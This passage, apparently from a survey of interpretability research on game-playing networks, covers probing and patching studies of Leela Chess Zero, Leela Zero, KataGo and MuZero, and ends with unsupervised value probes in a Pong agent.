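Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake through individual features of BT4. In the position they studied, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

The network does represent the facts that make the mate work. Black's rook does not defend h7, and a feature for squares the rook defends is inactive there. When Lin and colleagues activated that feature on h7, as though the rook defended it, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%.

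The mistake depends on a white pawn on g2 that has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and leaving it in place but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. Switching off this feature also weakened another that is active when the queens can be exchanged, and a feature for enemy rook and queen threats became active on g7 instead of g2. Lin and colleagues infer that the network gives too much weight to White's defences, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win.

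The pawn has a clear effect on the move choice, but most of the route from one to the other remains unexplained. Of the 62-point change, directly changing the queen-exchange feature raised the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, and copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the pawn capture by only 3.2. Still, the case resembles the forgotten puzzles, in that the network represents the tactical facts and information about defence shifts the choice towards another move.

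### Predicting the move

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which move Leela's network will choose without search in a forgotten puzzle. If they pick the legal move that leads to the position with the highest value head estimate, they will be wrong in at least 97.0% of these puzzles. If they pick the training target's top move, they will be wrong in 99.4%. Assuming that the network avoids risk would better predict the kind of move, but it would not identify which quiet move the network will choose.

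When the network plays without search, its value head can accurately estimate the result of a move but have no effect on whether the network chooses it. The value estimate, the training objective and the preferences that govern move choice can therefore differ within one system.

The evidence fits a rule of thumb favoring safety better than an objective that ranks safety above winning. Such a rule would usually help the policy match the search but sometimes outweigh a correct calculation. A network with an objective that ranked safety first should regularly reject moves that give up a piece. But this network solved 23,601 puzzles under the same filters that produced the 8,648 forgotten ones, and many of those solutions also begin by giving up a piece.

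Researchers also found this preference differently from how they find a board. A probe for a knight or for the third move recovers that information from the activations. Researchers calculate the steering direction by working backwards from the network's output, which gives a direction for almost any concept that the choice of moves affects, whether or not the network represents it. The experiments show that pushing along this direction changes which moves the network chooses, but they do not identify activations that store a preference for safety that someone could read before the network moves.

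## Go networks: patterns, ladders and an objective set partly outside the network

The preference behind Leela Chess Zero's cautious moves was hard to find because nobody had written it down. In KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, however, much of the criterion for choosing moves is explicit. Its network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and its search program contains a number that sets how much a large win is worth compared with a narrow one.

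In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid of points. Stones never move. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A group with no liberties comes off the board, and a group with only one is in *atari*, so the opponent can capture it next move. An *eye* is an empty point surrounded by a group. A group with two eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. *Ko* is a rule against repeating a position. At the end, each player scores a point for every point their stones occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus called *komi*, typically 7.5 points, for moving second.

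### Labels from players' comments

Chess researchers took most of their concepts from Stockfish's formula, but Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took theirs from human comments on Go games. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

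They recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment on each position, then fitted linear probes to predict those terms from each layer of two networks. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at a good amateur level. The other was ELF OpenGo, which learned by playing itself, like AlphaZero.

Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term higher than a position whose comment does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

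| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty point | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demand an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

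Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But some ordinary words also scored high, such as "opponents" (0.85 and 0.89), probably because it tends to appear alongside particular Go situations. The highest-scoring terms mostly concern the opening, so a probe could partly predict them from how few stones are on the board.

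The low scores are due more to the comments than to the networks. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly from the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms in comments. Reviewers often leave an obvious eye unmentioned and discuss things that never happened in the game, so a probe trained on comments has to predict what a reviewer would find worth mentioning.

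Probes predicted the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the terms best from later ones. This suggests that the terms correspond to more abstract features, although deciding what deserves a comment may itself depend on those features.

The two networks' probe scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words, even though one network was trained to copy people and the other to win. Some of this agreement must come from the shared labels, since an ambiguous word such as "up" is hard to predict from any network. Still, these probes would be a poor way to find out which network was trained to win.

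### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

A *ladder* is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly puts a group in atari and the defender extends it each time to gain a liberty. The stones form a diagonal staircase until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of liberties. But if one of the defender's stones already lies on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. Such a stone is called a *ladder breaker*, and it may be far from where the chase begins.

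*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) stud 
ies how Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, detects ladder breakers. Leela Zero receives only the stones from the last eight positions and the colour to move. KataGo would have been a poor choice because its input also includes ladder results computed by a separate program. Leela Zero's network has 40 layers of 256 *channels*, each a 19×19 grid with one number per point.

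Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker was present. Without a breaker, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%. With one, it gave 3.4%. Du then patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. The effect of this patching is

effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

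where each term is the average logarithm of the move's probability. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network behaved as though the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers, which changes only 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. Given the averages above, that would reduce the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

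Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer, so a distant breaker takes several layers to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 registers the breaker almost as early as this limit allows. Du concludes that Leela Zero uses simple rules of thumb here rather than playing the ladder out internally. Some channels seemed to play out the ladder, but they did not matter for the move.

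When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that no ladder existed, channel 118 looked almost the same but the policy changed completely, so the channel does not detect ladders either. Another part of the network must recognise the ladder and combine that information with the breaker signal. This later stage and the computation that produces the signal are both much more spread out. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the signal, and together they accounted for an effect of only 31.5%.

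These results cover one diagonal direction and two starting lengths. The network is less accurate on longer and shorter ladders, probably because players rarely play ladders out and the training games contain few long ones. Ladders in the other three directions seem to have their own early channels.

Du traced the value estimate back through the weights of the value head. The head combines the 256 channels into a single 19×19 grid, turns that grid into 256 numbers, and takes a weighted sum of them. Six of these numbers raise the value estimate, 49 lower it, and the rest have almost no effect. The numbers that raise it draw on a checkerboard pattern of points, and those that lower it draw on a second checkerboard, one column to the side.

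A ladder breaker affects the network's activations near the points where it matters, but the checkerboard patterns associated with value have no meaning in Go. Du could interpret them only by starting from an output already known to be the value estimate.

### An evaluation divided into points

KataGo's developer, David Wu, made its evaluation easier to read by giving the network more outputs. As Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the network predicts the following, along with its move probabilities:

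- the probability of winning
- a probability for each possible final margin
- the probability that each point on the board will belong to each player at the end

The last of these, called *ownership*, divides the result into parts that a player can check. If *oₗ* is the probability that Black will own point *l*, Black's expected margin is

margin = Σ (2*oₗ* − 1) − komi

A point that is 90% likely to be Black's contributes +0.8 to Black's expected margin. A disputed corner of 12 points, each with a probability of 50%, contributes nothing on average, but the margin changes by 24 points depending on which player takes the whole corner. Two positions with the same chance of winning can therefore have different ownership maps, which show where each game is still undecided.

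Wu added these outputs to speed up training. When a program loses because it misjudged one region, the game's result alone does not identify which part of the board was responsible. The ownership output gives the network a separate error for every point. In shorter training runs, removing the extra outputs and the related search features noticeably slowed learning.

The ownership map doesn't explain how the network arrives at its probability of winning. Both outputs come from a shared body and are trained on the same finished games, but the design doesn't require them to agree. The search chooses moves using the predicted result and margin, not ownership, so ownership is like an accurate probe that the developer built in.

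Predicted territory can also appear in a network that was not trained to evaluate positions. In a comment on Du's post, Wu describes an earlier, smaller network trained only to predict human moves. Its activations included a map that a Go player would recognise as likely territory, though Wu saw this in pictures of the activations and did not measure it with a probe. The map makes sense because players choose moves partly according to which areas are still in dispute.

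### Explaining the value by groups of stones

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, tried to break KataGo's probability of winning down into the effects of particular groups of stones. They measured White's advantage, *v*, as the log odds of a White win according to the network. They then removed stones from the board and recorded how *v* changed. For a set of stones *S*, the *interaction* is

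*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T*)

where the sum runs over every subset *T* of *S*, |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*, and *v*(*T*) is the advantage when only the stones in *T* remain out of those under study.

Suppose White's advantage is 0 without stones *a* and *b*, 0.2 with only *a*, 0.3 with only *b*, and 1.5 with both. The interaction between *a* and *b* is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.0, so the pair is worth 1.0 more than the two stones separately, perhaps because together they complete an eye.

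All the interactions together always add up to the network's value, whatever the network computes, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of anything. The useful test is whether a few interactions are enough to reproduce the value. Ten stones have 1,024 subsets, and each extra stone doubles the number, so Zhou and colleagues studied only ten stones at a time and treated the rest of the board as a fixed background.

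Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible, but most of the important ones involved many stones. Interactions among many stones are hard to understand and rarely apply to other boards. In one example, three interactions, each among three stones, carried over to another board, but one among eight stones did not.

Part of the problem comes from removing stones. Real games have nearly equal numbers of black and white stones, so KataGo's training included few boards where one player is far behind in stones. On such boards, removing one more stone barely changes its estimate. Adding up the effects of small groups of stones therefore overshoots, and the formula needs terms for larger groups to cancel the excess.

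Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average advantage for each difference in stone numbers. They also tried penalising interactions of six or more stones. The correction weakened large interactions and left more than 90% of interactions with small effects. But the simpler patterns describe an adjusted value rather than KataGo's own, and any such penalty favours simple patterns.

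The explanation is still long, usually 100 to 250 interactions for a single position, although it covers only ten stones. Professional players could make sense of some of the recurring shapes, but others confused them. For example, two groups of three stones shared two stones but had opposite effects, +1.00 for White in one case and −1.15 in the other.

### Which parts of the goal users can change

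A KataGo user can change what counts as winning without retraining the network. The network's inputs include komi and the rules on ko and on capturing one's own stones. During training, Wu drew komi at random, usually close to 7 points but occasionally far from it. Users can also choose between counting territory alone and counting stones as well in the sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*.

A second part of the goal is in the search program. AlphaZero's search sought only good results, but KataGo's also gives some weight to the margin. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, under the name lightvector, calls the quantity that KataGo maximises *utility*. For a final margin *x*, it is

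*u*(*x*) = sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board, *x*₀ is the margin the network predicts before the search begins, and *c* is the weight on the margin. The arctan function levels off, so the program gains little by pursuing an unlikely, enormous win. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

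AlphaGo, trained only on wins and losses, sometimes gave away points in the endgame when it was already winning. According to KataGo's description of its features, giving weight to the score margin reduces such play and helps in handicap games, where the program starts far behind.

The weight can determine which move the program plays. Suppose Black has two options on a full-sized board with komi of 7.5 and a predicted margin of 11.5 points. The safe move is certain to win by 1.5 points. The risky move has a 95% chance of winning by 21.5 points and a 5% chance of losing by 8.5. KataGo approximates the possible margins with a bell curve, but exact figures are enough to show the effect.

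With *c* = 0.4, the utilities are:

- Safe move: 1 + 0.4 × (−0.31) = **0.88**
- Ambitious move: (0.95 − 0.05) + 0.4 × 0.27 = **1.01**

| Weight on the margin | Safe move | Ambitious move | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Safe |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | Safe |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.01 | Ambitious |

The preference switches when *c* is about 0.17. The network's weights, activations and predictions for each position are the same in every row, so someone who could read all of them perfectly would still need *c* to predict the move.

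Changing komi also reverses the choice, but here the search program stays the same and the network has to produce different predictions from the same stones. The safe move leaves Black 9 points ahead before komi. If komi rises from 7.5 to 9.5, Black loses by half a point. Even with *c* = 0, the safe move now has a utility of −1, while the ambitious move still has 0.90.

So the goal is only partly outside the network. The policy head learned to match searches that gave weight to the margin, so its suggestions should already favour moves that score well under that weighting. Setting *c* to zero after training changes how the search compares results, but not the network's initial move suggestions. Without search, the setting would have no effect.

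Another setting lets a user make KataGo play as though it were much stronger or weaker than its opponent, and it then favours safer or more aggressive moves depending on who is ahead. The user can therefore request a safe style, whereas Sandmann and colleagues had to infer one from Leela Chess Zero's moves.

These settings would allow a test that chess networks do not. A researcher could keep the stones fixed, vary komi, and look for activations that change with the winning threshold but not with the board. None of the Go studies described here ran this test. Leela Zero might support a rougher version, because two of its input grids indicate the colour to move and therefore whether that player gives or receives komi. According to a comment on Du's post, people have tried values between the two used in training. Smaller networks often gave sensible results, but some larger ones gave nonsensical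 ones.

### Any win, or the best move?

Even when a program's utility is written down, it leaves some choices open. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the program on endgame puzzles that another program can solve perfectly. They distinguished moves that preserve the best possible result from the smaller set that also make the largest local gain.

In 125 positions from perfectly played endgames, KataGo's strong network, without search, preserved the best result 92.6% of the time but made the largest local gain only 82.4% of the time. In 345 easier positions, the figures were 100% and 72.8%. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win rather than learning small differences between moves.

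That fits the data, but the design of the puzzles offers a simpler explanation. The 125 positions come from puzzles in which perfect play wins by half a point, so every winning move secures the same margin. Neither term of KataGo's utility rewards the larger local gain. Go theorists use that standard, but KataGo was not trained to meet it, just as the Hex agent was not trained to avoid wasted moves in a game it had already won.

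Other mistakes in these puzzles were errors of evaluation. In one puzzle, KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, although one move wins by force, and more than 200,000 steps of search did not correct this. In another, KataGo found a winning move after a short search but no longer chose it after a longer one.

### When the evaluation is confidently wrong

Some opponents can deliberately cause much larger errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. By Husna and Müller's account, these programs won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% when it used some search. One attack targets a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to prevent the group's capture.

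KataGo's utility is written in the search program and strongly penalises a lost game, so KataGo must have lost the group because the search received wrong predictions. Someone who saw only the moves might instead suspect that its objective gave no weight to losing the group.

In another comment on Du's post, Wu suggests that the error might come from how the network counts eyes. The network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may count eyes by passing partial counts along a group. In a ring, the same partial count could travel round and be added again until the group appears to have two eyes and so to be permanently safe. Training would seldom correct this, because large rings are rare and groups that really have two or more eyes are nearly always safe. Wu saw the same misjudgement in four separately trained programs, but nobody had yet traced the counting inside a network.

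Wu also thinks that programs that give the margin a lot of weight may be easier to attack. They tend to answer fewer of the opponent's moves and play for points elsewhere instead, which gives the attacker several moves in a row around the ring. If so, the weight on the margin affects how often KataGo loses because of the error, even though it does not cause the error.

Later versions of the network also predict the error in their own evaluations. According to KataGo's documentation, training compares each evaluation with the search's evaluations over the next few turns, and the search then gives less weight to uncertain positions. The predicted error usually rises during fights and falls once they are settled. But the search relies on the same network, so if both misjudge a ring for many turns, their evaluations will agree and the predicted error can stay low.

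## MuZero: whether a network trained on value keeps the board

When KataGo's search tries out a sequence of moves, a program that knows the rules computes each new position and gives it to the network. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches without such a program. Its network receives the real position before each move, but it has to predict everything after that from its own activations. Unlike Othello-GPT, which built a board it never received, MuZero starts from the real board, and the question is whether it keeps track of that board when it is trained to predict only moves and results.

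### Planning without a board

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three networks and trained them together:

- The *representation network* turns the recent positions into a list of activations called the hidden state: *s*₀ = *h*(positions).
- The *dynamics network* takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ).
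- The *prediction network* turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value estimate: (**p**ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ).

To evaluate a capture and the opponent's recapture, the search applies the dynamics network twice and then reads the value estimate. It never produces a board for either simulated move.

For training, MuZero takes a position from a finished game, runs the dynamics network through the five moves that followed, and adds up the errors:

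loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + ℓᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + ℓᵖ(**π**ₖ, **p**ₖ)] + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *k* runs from 0 to 5, *u* is the actual reward, *z* is the result of the game, **π** is the search's move probabilities, and each ℓ measures an error. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with a board.

The search also relies much less on the rules than AlphaZero's does. The rules exclude illegal moves only in the real position. After that, the network has to give illegal moves low probabilities, and it is trained to keep predicting the same result once a game is over. Part of the goal has therefore moved from the rules into the network, as a learned prediction of who has won, but the instruction to prefer high values is still in the search program.

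MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its search also performed as well as one that used a perfect simulator, even at 100 times the thinking time used in training.

### What a model can leave out

The theory behind this approach is *value equivalence*. Two models of a game are value equivalent if they yield the same values, even if one of them discards facts about the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this with one step of the Bellman equation:

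*T*_π *v*(*s*) = average of [*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is a position that the model predicts will follow, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies π and a set of functions *v* if they produce the same result for every pair of π and *v*. As the sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model is left.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker standard, requiring only that each policy have the same long-run value in the model as in the real game. Many imperfect models can meet this standard even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them still finds the best play. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error by this standard, so reducing the loss pushes the network towards a model that meets it.

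A model of this kind can ignore anything that never affects the result. Dead cells in Hex are an example, because the same player wins no matter who fills them. Suppose one dead cell holds a red stone and another holds a blue stone. Swapping the stones gives a different board, but the same cells remain empty and every continuation has the same winner. A model could give both boards the same hidden state and still predict every result correctly. No probe could then recover from the hidden state which stone is where.

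Almost any piece in an ordinary chess or Go position could matter after some sequence of moves. But MuZero trains only on moves from its own games. If White has a forced checkmate in two moves, a black pawn on the far side of the board may not affect any prediction MuZero is trained on.

### Errors in trained models

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether trained networks are value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward those actions earned.

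Predictions for an agent's own behaviour were nearly exact over short sequences, but the errors grew as the sequences got longer and as the actions became less likely under the agent's policy. When He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance and let the search explore all actions equally, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. This test was harsher than normal play because they had also removed the value network from the search to isolate the model.

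A MuZero network can lose a fact about the board because the fact doesn't affect the game's result or because the network never learned to preserve it. Only the first is the efficient loss of information that value equivalence describes.

### Hidden states in ordinary MuZero networks

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) looked directly at the hidden states of an unmodified MuZero on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity describe the scene completely, and the hidden state had only four numbers.

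De Vries and colleagues followed a successful run through MuZero's hidden space in two ways. In one, the representation network encoded each real observation. In the other, it encoded only the first observation, and the dynamics network predicted the later hidden states from the actions. The two paths should coincide, but the researchers repeatedly saw the predicted one move into a different region. The predicted states could still store the car's position in a different form, and that difference alone might make a probe fitted only to encoded states fail on predicted ones.

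The encoded states largely preserved the map of positions and velocities, although training did not require this. The map was stretched so that low-value states lay at one end and high-value states at the other. In MountainCar, value also reflects how many steps remain to the goal, so the pictures do not show whether the space is organised by value or by steps remaining.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand, Walker and colleagues came closer to a proper probe. They trained a decoder to redraw the screen from MuZero's hidden states in two video games, without letting its errors change the rest of the network. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoder could place the player's character precisely at the current step but not five steps ahead. When they let the decoder's errors shape the hidden states, the decoder could place the character at later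 steps too.

The character's position clearly matters to the score, so the network seems to have failed to learn it rather than discarded it as unnecessary. Training MuZero to redraw the screen also raised its average score over 16 such games from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the maximum. The decoding evidence consists of example pictures, with no accuracy figures.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found the same pattern with a decoder fitted to frozen networks. Their system, EfficientZero, is MuZero with an added *consistency loss* that pulls each imagined hidden state towards the encoding of what really happened next. Without this loss, the decoder could redraw the current screen but not the imagined ones. The network learned from only about two hours of play, and the decoder may have failed because the imagined states used a different code, as in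 MountainCar.

A more accurate model does not always improve play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made its model more accurate but left performance about the same. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) found a similar gap between model accuracy and performance in TD-MPC2, a control system that, like MuZero, learns from rewards without reconstructing its input. TD-MPC2 learned to swing up a pole from camera images, but after ten steps its predicted states accounted for only 29.6% of the variation in the encoded states. When it received positions and velocities directly, the figure was 97.4%.

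To see how the image version could still succeed, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy outputs and planned with the dynamics alone. Performance fell sharply because the learned outputs had been compensating for a poor model of the scene.

None of these experiments fitted a probe to an ordinary MuZero trained on a board game. This is a large gap in the evidence, because MuZero's model seems to be much more accurate in Go than in Atari, and a board has no blurred or moving objects to track.

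### Go and Gomoku boards after imagined moves

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, decoded boards, but from modified MuZero networks. They trained the networks on 9×9 Go and on Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. A decoder reconstructed the board from the hidden state after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined moves.

With no imagined moves, the decoded stones were accurate in Go, but in Gomoku, which has a larger board, some were blurry and misplaced. The decoded boards stayed fairly accurate over a few imagined moves but were blurry by 20, though training covered only five. Boards from early in training, which the final network no longer encountered, were decoded less accurately.

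These results do not show that an ordinary MuZero keeps a readable board, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder and the player together:

total loss = MuZero's loss + λ × decoder's error

Unlike an ordinary probe's error, the decoder's error changed the hidden states too, so training directly rewarded the network for keeping the board.

Guei and colleagues also trained networks without a decoder, but used them only to compare playing strength. The Go network with a decoder was 89 Elo points stronger, but the difference is probably noise, because ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend when they varied λ and added a consistency loss. Freezing the networks trained without a decoder and then fitting one to them would have tested whether the board was readable without training for it.

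In experiments with λ below 1, the decoder misplaced stones in a ko, although the strongest Go network had the lowest λ, 0.1. Perhaps the network keeps such details only when it is trained strongly enough to do so. However, a smaller λ also trains the decoder more weakly, so the decoder may be causing the mistakes.

MuZero's search can continue after a game has ended, and the value estimates held up better there than the decoded boards. In one Gomoku example, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded board was blurry, but the value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves past the end. The network had learned to preserve the result in these positions, but the decoder could not have learned what they look like because they never occur in real games.

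Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well with an unreliable model. The search averages many value estimates, and in Go some are too high and others too low. If the true value is 0.6, estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 are both poor, but their average is correct. More search improved play in both board games, but very large searches made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

### Would an optimal player discard the board?

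Commenters on Nanda's Othello-GPT work disagreed about whether a network trained on value would keep a readable board. One suggested training a network on legal moves first, then freezing it and training extra layers to play well, so that the strong player would inherit a readable board. Another replied that this would fail in the limit, because training only on reward gives an agent no reason to represent facts that don't affect reward. All optimal agents should therefore end up value equivalent and ignore the rest of the board. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, the optimal agent would press it and learn nothing about Othello. Chess endgame tables, which list perfect moves, likewise contain no human concepts.

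A third commenter doubted that this applies to real networks. Training usually stops long before a network is optimal, and different networks can play the same moves, some using a board and others using rules of thumb. It matters which of these solutions training tends to find, and that does not follow from a theorem about optimal play. The defender of the first view partly agreed, and expected most large networks to retain much of what they had learned about the world. Small networks trained to copy a large one's behaviour might still lose it.

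The first view is stronger than the theory supports. A value-equivalent model can drop irrelevant facts, but it doesn't have to, since a perfect model of the board is value equivalent too. Something else, such as limited capacity or the penalty on large weights, has to favour the smaller model. The defender also thought that the Othello network trained on championship games had discarded much of its board, but that network was trained to imitate people rather than to earn reward, and on far fewer games.

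The experiments mostly support the sceptic. The agents in He et al. were not value equivalent even for their own behaviour, and the Chaser network lost information that affected its score. In MountainCar, the network kept most of the scene although nothing in its training required it to. The decoding studies show that the defender was right that a reconstruction loss is an easy way to preserve the board. It remains unknown whether the board stays readable through several imagined moves in an ordinary MuZero trained on chess or Go.

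A researcher could test this directly in Hex by freezing an ordinary MuZero and fitting probes for the colour of stones in dead cells and in cells that still matter. If the network discards what is irrelevant, the probes should fail on dead cells first. If it loses information regardless of relevance, they should get worse on both kinds of cell as the number of imagined moves grows.

Even a clear result would not identify the objective. A cell that is dead in Hex is also dead in Misère Hex, so a network could safely discard the same facts in both games.

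## A Pong agent: looking for value in a network trained to act

MuZero and the chess and Go engines output a value estimate, so researchers don't have to search for one. Other agents choose their actions with a network that has no such output. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues trained agents of this kind to play Pong, then looked for a value estimate inside the network that picks the actions. They describe the work as an initial exploration and give no accuracy figures, but it is a clear example of facts about the scene being mistaken for an evaluation.

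In Pong, two players slide paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Each agent sees the last four frames of the screen, without the score. The program mirrors the picture for one player, so both agents see themselves on the same side.

The agents learned through PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that trains two networks together. The policy network gives a probability for each paddle movement, and the value network predicts future reward. When an action turns out better than the value network predicted, training makes that action more likely. In the agent that Dumas and colleagues mostly studied, the two networks shared no weights, unlike Leela's two heads, which share a body. The policy network plays alone after training, so deleting the value network would not have changed the agent's actions. Dumas and colleagues also trained agents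 whose policy and value networks shared a body, but did not inspect them.

Dumas and colleagues expected that the policy network would need to represent value internally to choose well. They hoped to find this representation, then locate the objective behind the agent's choices and perhaps replace it.

### Searching for a concept by its shape

A supervised probe needs labels, and nobody has labels for a network's objective. Hänni, one of the four researchers on the Pong study, had earlier suggested working without labels by writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then searching the activations for something that satisfies them. Someone who believed that a network assigned utilities to outcomes could then look for activations that behave like a utility without knowing the utilities in advance.

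This approach is based on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. CCS trains a probe to meet this condition, without labels showing which text is true.

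Pong has a similar relation. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the value of a position for one player should be minus its value for the other. The method has three steps:

1. Two agents play each other, and the researchers record every moment from both players' views, *s* and *s*′.
2. They run both views through the same network and collect the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a probe *f*, whose output should lie between −1 and +1, to make this loss small:

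*L* = (*f*(*s*) + *f*(*s*′))² + α[(1 − |*f*(*s*)|)² + (1 − |*f*(*s*′)|)²]

The first term is zero when the two values are exactly opposite. With that term alone, the probe could output 0 every time, so the second term penalises outputs close to 0. The weight α sets the strength of this penalty.

We can compute the loss at two moments of a game, with α = 0.5. In the first, the ball has just passed the opponent's paddle, and a good value probe gives +0.9 from the player's view and −0.8 from the opponent's. The loss is (0.1)² + 0.5 × (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.035. In the second, the ball is travelling towards an opponent who is well placed to return it. The game is nearly even, so the probe gives +0.1 and −0.1, and the loss is 0 + 0.5 × (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.81.

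For comparison, a probe unrelated to value gives +1 if the ball is moving away from the player and −1 if it is moving towards them.

| Probe | Ball past the opponent | Even rally | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good value estimate | 0.035 | 0.81 | 0.845 |
| Direction of the ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The direction of the ball gets a perfect score for any α. The value estimate scores badly in the even rally because it correctly reflects that neither player is ahead. Reversing the sign of *f* also leaves the loss unchanged, so the method cannot distinguish a high chance of winning from a high chance of losing, as with the two heads in losing chess.

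### What the probes found

Dumas and colleagues also trained supervised probes as a baseline, using the value network's output for each screen as the label. They judged the results by watching the probes' readings during play.

| Probe | Where | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Value network, late layers | Value, with some versions of the second term |
| Unsupervised | Value network, early layers | Often the ball's side or direction |
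| Unsupervised | Policy network | The ball's side or direction |
| Supervised | Policy network | Value |

The success in the value network is the least surprising result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer, so that layer must contain a direction for value. The policy network's design does not guarantee such a direction.

A commenter asked whether an internal criterion was more likely to be in the middle of the policy network than at the end. Dumas and colleagues had tried the middle layers, where the ball's side and direction were especially prominent. Changing α did not help much, as the table of losses suggested.

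Value was also hard to find in this agent because its value network rated most positions as about even until the ball had gone past a paddle, when the point was already decided. For most of each rally, the estimate the researchers were looking for was therefore close to 0, the number their loss penalises most. They suggest trying a game in which the agent's estimate changes more steadily.

The same commenter proposed a good test, using artificial screens in which the paddle misses the ball by a growing distance. If the ball is held in place, the output of a probe for the ball's side or direction should stay the same, while the output of a probe for value should fall once the paddle is too far away to reach the ball.

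### Why the ball passes for value

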